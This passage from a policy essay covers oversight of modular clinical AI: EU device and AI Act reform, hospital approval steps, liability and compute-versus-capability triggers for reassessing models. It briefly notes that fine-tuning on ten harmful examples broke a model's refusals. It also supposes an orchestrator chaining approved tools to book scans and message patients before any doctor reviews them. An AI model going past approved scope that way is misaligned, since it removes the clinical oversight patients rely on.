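The second would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, a list of product laws whose sections determine how the Act applies to each kind of product. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, but only a few of the Act's articles apply to those in Section B. Lawmakers are supposed to add matching requirements to the Section B product laws later. The few articles that apply do not include the rules on substantial modification and on becoming a provider, so after the move, device law would govern changes to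 a nodule tool.

The 2026 amendments left medical devices in Section A. They moved machinery to Section B, and the Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. The amendments still affect devices, because they postpone the high-risk rules to August 2028 and require the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 which of the AI Act's duties can be limited where product law already gives equal or better protection.

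That second power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, according to the text on EUR-Lex. It could therefore limit the Article 25 rule that turns a hospital into a provider, but not the Article 43 duty to repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Any limit must not lower the overall level of protection.

The device reform is not yet law, because the European Parliament and the national governments still have to agree on a final text. Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026, and RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee's version largely keeps the Commission's proposal. TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, complained on the day of the vote about exemptions from the AI Act, which suggests that the committee kept the move to Section B in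 some form.

TÜV-Verband also warned that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. In September, TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) had objected to using the device reform to take devices out of the AI Act. TÜV-Verband's members include companies that earn money from such checks, but the concern is reasonable. Under the present rules, a device counts as high-risk only if it needs a third-party assessment, so any device that no longer needed one would also no longer have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

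Industry is more pleased. Pharma Deutschland's *MDR-Reform* welcomes the committee's report and puts the potential savings at €3.3 billion a year. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reports that MedTech Europe, the device makers' association, broadly supports the parallel changes to the rules on laboratory tests and wants some of those changes strengthened. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, also welcomed the proposal, and stressed that simpler rules must fully protect patients.

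Change control plans would probably help patients whose hospitals now wait for better versions of a tool. But the reform would also make updates like System A's in Schnurr's example easier and more frequent, since that update followed a plan its vendor had declared in advance. Before agreeing to a plan, a certifier could ask the vendor which other products rely on the tool's scores, and require the vendor, as a condition of the plan, to notify the makers of those products and hospitals in advance.

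## Who approves a new capability, including one added without training

After a company gets legal permission to sell a nodule tool, someone at the hospital still has to decide whether to connect it, what it may do and who can switch it off. The developer of a general model faces a similar decision when it gives the model a web browser or more time to reason, because the system can then do more without any change to its weights.

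### Voluntary frameworks for hospitals

American hospitals have plenty of advice on these decisions but few binding rules. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which works with health systems, technology companies and patient groups. The guidance covers tools that a hospital buys or builds and AI embedded in other products, including those for scheduling and billing. It recommends a formal governance structure led by someone with technical expertise, and regular reports to the hospital's board.

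CHAI followed this with detailed playbooks on 27 May 2026. According to its *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026), more than 150 health AI leaders contributed. CHAI describes the controls as a baseline for each organisation to interpret in its own context. The Joint Commission has also launched a voluntary certification (24x7, *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use of AI Healthcare Certification*). The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) points out that the programme assesses how an organisation governs AI and doesn't evaluate individual products or uses, so a certified hospital could still have an assistant that measures nodules badly.

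Guidance specific to AI agents has begun to appear. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, reports that the American Medical Association published a framework in October and that industry groups are writing such guidance because there is no federal regulation.

### Admitting a tool step by step

A hospital that combined these frameworks with a silent trial like the one Mass General Brigham ran might approve the nodule tool in eight steps.

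1. A department states the purpose. "Measure nodules on screening scans for a radiologist who is reading the same scan" is specific enough to test, and "help with chest imaging" is not. *Project Management and AI Portfolio Governance*, a guide for academic medical centres, sorts proposals into tiers by risk. Those in Tier 3 need a dedicated risk assessment and sign-off from lawyers, the head of information security and clinical leaders.
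2. The hospital collects the supplier's evidence. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend asking how the supplier tested the tool for its intended use, how it checked for bias, and whether it will tune or validate the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's patients. For higher-risk products, the guide for academic centres also requires a model card, a standard summary of the training data, performance in different groups, intended uses and known limitations.
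3. Staff test the tool on local scans, through the assistant that will call it.
4. The hospital sets permissions. The nodule tool needs chest scans but not psychiatric notes, and it has no reason to write to the patient record. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend strict access controls, regular audits of the access logs and the minimum necessary data.
5. Someone enters the tool in an inventory. IHI's *AI Governance*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, recommends an active list of every AI tool in use. For a modular system, the entry should also name the orchestrator that calls the tool and any system that uses its results.
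6. The tool runs for a trial period, first silently and then with a few doctors. The hospital decides beforehand how long the trial will last and which results would end it.
7. One person becomes the owner. The guide for academic centres requires a named champion for every project, however low the risk. Duke-Margolis (2026), from a health policy institute at Duke University, also wants clear ownership of a tool's risks for as long as the hospital uses it.
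8. The owner writes down the conditions for withdrawal. The hospital might suspend the nodule tool after one measurement filed under the wrong patient, or after a month in which radiologists corrected more than 10% of its volumes. The owner also needs the authority to switch it off at night without calling a committee.

The second step may soon become harder. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a proposed federal rule, HTI-5, that would remove disclosure requirements for AI inside certified health record software, which more than 96% of US hospitals use. Supporters say the change would remove barriers to development. According to the article, the disclosures were mainly meant for the procurement officers and quality committees who compare suppliers and audit models, and these people would lose a standard minimum of information. A large hospital could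 ask for the same facts in its contracts, but a small one has less bargaining power.

Retraining needs nearly all of these steps too, though some take more work and others less. The purpose and the local test have to cover the model's older tasks as well as nodule measurement. Permissions may need little attention if the retrained model uses only the connections it already had. The hospital also has to approve the use of patient data for training. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend that data agreements list the permitted uses, forbid re-identifying patients, and consider who has rights over the model's outputs. Withdrawing a capability is less selective, because the hospital has to restore the old weights and lose every other improvement from the same training.

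IHI also warns against evaluating tools too much. If a hospital sent every change through all eight steps, a backlog would soon form and staff would find ways to avoid the process. The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest asking how close a tool is to decisions about patient care and what could go wrong if it performed poorly. They recommend checking tools that inform clinical decisions more often than those that help with paperwork. By that standard, correcting a spelling mistake in the nodule tool's description needs an entry in the inventory and a few test calls, while permission to order scans needs all eight steps.

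### Capabilities that arrive without an application

An approval process covers only the tools that someone submits to it. Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reports that almost every health system now has an intake process for new AI, but that AI features switched on inside existing business software do not go through it. It also reports few clear answers about who checks a tool 18 months after launch. CHCANYS, an association of community health centres in New York State, sensibly advises centres that are starting to govern AI to begin with an inventory of the tools they already use.

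A modular system can also gain an ability without training, by combining tools that the hospital has already approved. Suppose the hospital separately approved a tool that finds nodules, a tool that books scans and a tool that sends messages to patients. An orchestrator that can call all three can find a nodule, book a follow-up scan and tell the patient before any doctor has looked at the images, even though nobody approved that sequence.

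The number of possible handovers grows faster than the number of tools. If any tool's output can go to any other, *n* tools allow

*n* × (*n* − 1)

handovers. Ten tools allow 90 and eleven allow 110, so the eleventh adds 20, although the committee sees one application. Most of these handovers will never happen or will do no harm. The hospital can deal with the rest by approving routes as well as tools. For example, the connecting software could refuse to pass anything from the nodule tool to the messaging tool until a doctor has signed it.

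A change in the orchestrator's autonomy should also get a new approval. Lu and colleagues use a scale on which a Level 1 agent carries out a task that a person has specified, while a Level 2 agent works out the subtasks for each case and picks its own tools. They classify a system by how it behaves when running, not by what its developers call it. A new prompt could move the nodule assistant from Level 1 to Level 2 even if the model and tools stayed the same. Lu and colleagues found no regulator clearance for autonomous diagnosis among the pathology systems they reviewed.

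### Gottlieb's proposal for academic medical centres

In the United States, the legal status of models that hospitals build themselves is uncertain. The researcher Weissman, quoted by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, says most academic centres consider their own systems exempt from FDA oversight because they believe it applies only to companies that market across state lines. Weissman adds that the current rules don't account for how hospitals will oversee the systems they build.

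Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, proposed in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026 that Congress create a specific framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. The framework would regulate these models, but not as commercial devices. Three experts whom RAPS interviewed supported the plan. A year earlier, Gottlieb had criticised the FDA's approach to medical AI in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*.

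There is a good argument for treating commercial and in-house models differently. A company sells one version of its tool to hospitals whose patients it never sees, whereas an academic centre uses its model on its own patients and can follow their outcomes. If the centre had to prepare a commercial submission for each improvement, it might leave a known fault unfixed. But without any outside oversight, the people who built the model could be the only ones who judged it.

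The proposal also has weaknesses. A wrongly measured nodule does the patient the same harm whether Fujifilm or the hospital's own engineers made the software, so a company could fairly complain if only its version needed clearance. The line between commercial and in-house software is also hard to draw for a modular system. An academic centre might connect a commercial nodule tool to a general model from OpenAI and write only the prompt and the connecting software. Congress would have to decide whether the centre had "developed" the result, and whether it could share the system with a smaller hospital in the same group. Community hospitals that assemble similar systems would be outside the framework, though they usually have fewer staff to test them.

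Penn LDI describes an alternative modelled on CLIA, the federal programme for clinical laboratories, in which oversight depends on how complex a test is and how much harm an error could do. People can take a pregnancy test at home, while harder tests need trained laboratory staff. Applied to AI, this would let a hospital run a scheduling assistant with little supervision, but to run an assistant that recommends treatment, the hospital would have to show that it had the necessary staff and procedures. This approach suits assembled systems better than Gottlieb's does, because it would regulate the hospital's ability to run them, regardless of who built each part.

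### When every tool worked as specified

Suppose a patient who has had cancer comes in for a scan. The nodule tool correctly measures a nodule at 7 mm, and the guideline search retrieves the advice for that size from a guideline that excludes people with a history of cancer. The assistant recommends a scan in a year, a busy doctor agrees, and the nodule turns out to be a metastasis. Both tools met their specifications, but the assistant combined the measurement with advice that did not apply to this patient.

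If one company sold the whole assistant, that company would naturally answer for the combination. If the hospital connected the parts, each supplier can show that its part worked, and only the hospital chose to combine them. The doctor who accepted the advice also bears some responsibility, but the hospital should not rely on that as its main safeguard, particularly if the summary didn't say which guideline the assistant had used.

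Two federal proposals would affect how American courts divide liability in such a case. Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care* describes the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill of September 2025 that would let people sue AI developers for defective design or failure to warn. A discussion draft from March 2026, the Trump America AI Act, would allow courts to treat an organisation that "substantially modifies" an AI system as a developer. If the original developer and that organisation both contributed to the harm, liability would be joint and several, so the patient could generally recover the full amount from either. Baker Donelson warns that hospitals that fine-tune or heavily customise AI would have to ask whether they count as developers. It is unclear whether connecting a guideline search to a nodule tool would count as substantial modification.

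In August 2026, the American Medical Association announced a framework for clinical AI liability that calls for clear accountability. Penn LDI reports that Bergman, Emanuel and Wachter go further and support licensing clinical AI, especially systems that plan and carry out tasks without human supervision. They want Congress to set up an Office of Clinical AI Oversight inside the health department. Licensing the finished agent would at least require someone to examine how its parts work together, but it would not settle who pays when a licensed agent is wrong.

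Until the law is settled, a hospital can assign responsibility internally. Each tool's owner is responsible for that tool, and a separate person should own the workflow, with the authority to stop it even when every tool is working. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to discuss responsibility for monitoring before they sign a contract, and to set up a channel through which suppliers announce updates. They also recommend treating AI failures like other patient safety events, and sharing them without names through an independent organisation. A useful report on the 7 mm nodule would include the guideline passage, the tool calls and the assistant's instruction for combining them, because other hospitals would learn little from a report that blamed only "the AI".

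### How much a developer can add without training

Developers of general models have known for years that tools and surrounding software can make a model much more capable. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues reviewed such improvements in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The review covered tool use, better prompts, software that lets a model work in steps, methods that pick the best of several answers, and better training data. Some of these needed fine-tuning, which typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

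To compare improvements on different tasks, they estimated a compute-equivalent gain, *k*:

*P*<sub>enhanced</sub>(*C*) = *P*<sub>plain</sub>(*kC*)

Here *C* is the computation used in training and *P* is the score on a test. If *k* is 5, the model with the addition does as well as a plain model trained with five times as much computation. Most of the surveyed additions had a *k* above 5, and some above 20. These were rough estimates from other people's published results on models that are now very old, and a gain on one test may not carry over to another. The estimates are best read as early evidence that the effect was large.

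The setup can still matter a great deal. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup for ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the higher score, and Zvi Mowshowitz quoted its figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The scores do not show which part of the adapted setup helped, or whether a hospital's software would have a similar effect. Additions can also lower a score, as GPT-5's fell when Gao and colleagues offered it tools.

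### The European one-third threshold

The European Commission had to decide when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one. Schnurr summarises the principle in its guidelines of July 2025, which is that the change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical indicator, the Commission chose computation. A modifier becomes a provider if

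*C*<sub>modification</sub> > *C*<sub>original</sub> / 3

where both terms are training computation, measured in arithmetic operations. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines substitute a fixed one. It is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for other general-purpose models. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

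A hospital would almost never reach this threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each word or part of a word, so a model with 30 billion weights and 10 trillion pieces of text needs about

6 × (3 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × 10<sup>13</sup> = 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>

operations, and a third of that is 6 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Fine-tuning all the weights on 100 million pieces of medical text takes about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>, which is some 33,000 times too small. The fine-tuning on ten harmful examples that broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals would have been smaller still. Connecting a tool uses no training computation at all, so no number of tools could ever cross the line.

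The threshold was designed to determine who takes on the duties of a model provider, not to identify every risky change. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, under which a hospital can become the provider by connecting a tool, but those rules apply only if the system has a high-risk purpose. A company could make a general assistant far more capable by giving it a browser, a code environment and a long memory, without reaching the threshold or coming under the high-risk rules.

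The few organisations that do exceed the threshold may be exempt from a model provider's duties if they keep the model for internal use. Schnurr explains that this narrow exemption does not apply if the internal process is essential to a service for others, if it affects people's rights, or if the model poses systemic risk. A hospital that used such a model to help choose treatments would be unlikely to qualify.

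### What makes a developer reassess its model

Developers' own frameworks have mostly moved towards using capability as the trigger for assessment. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, since replaced, required a full assessment when a model was notably more capable in risky fields, defined as a fourfold increase in "effective compute", or when six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. The second condition would eventually cover better tools and prompts because it was based on elapsed time.

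OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered agents that substantially extended what AI could do, including important ones used only inside the company, and significant new features that made an earlier report on a model out of date. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also describes reviews as a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 called for another assessment when a later version of a model had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better.

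The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, comes closest to covering capabilities added without training. Companies that sign it agree to update their report on a high-capability model when they have good reason to think that its conclusions no longer hold. Examples include further training, access to additional tools and more computation at run time. The company still judges whether a change is material, and it has a commercial reason to decide that a popular new feature is not.

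### Triggers based on compute and on capability

A compute threshold is easy to apply. A developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will use before it starts, so it can plan the safety work, and a regulator can check the figure later. Nobody can lower the figure by choosing an easy test. The threshold also exempts the many small organisations whose fine-tuning falls far below it.

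Advocates of capability triggers reply that computation is only a stand-in for what a system can do, and a worsening one if tools and software supply more of the gains. A capability trigger follows the risk directly, but someone has to run the tests, and the result depends on how they run them. If a developer had set its limit at 80% on a test like ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra would have stayed below it on the standard setup and exceeded it on the adapted one. The approach is also circular, because the developer has to test a change to find out whether it needed testing.

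The two approaches, and a third based on what the system can reach, would treat the same changes differently:

| Change | More than one third of original training compute? | Higher score on a capability test? | New tools or access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting a web browser and a code environment | No | Possibly, if someone repeats the test with them | Yes |
| Letting the model reason ten times longer | No | Possibly | No |
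| Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples | No | Probably not, though refusals may fail | No |
| Heavy further training on weather records | Yes | Perhaps only in forecasting | No |

Computation can reasonably determine which developers the rules cover, but it is a poor guide to when those developers should test again. A developer could instead run a short set of capability and refusal tests each time it fine-tunes the model, adds a tool, widens access or greatly increases reasoning time, and repeat the full assessment only if the results change. Schnurr suggests that performance thresholds could make the EU's rules on modified systems more predictable, provided the thresholds do not favour one technology over another.

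The short tests should use the strongest setup that customers are likely to build, because customers will keep improving their setups. A developer can't try every tool that someone may connect, so it also needs a margin between the score at which it acts and the score it considers dangerous. A margin of 20 points would have been too small on ARC-AGI-3.
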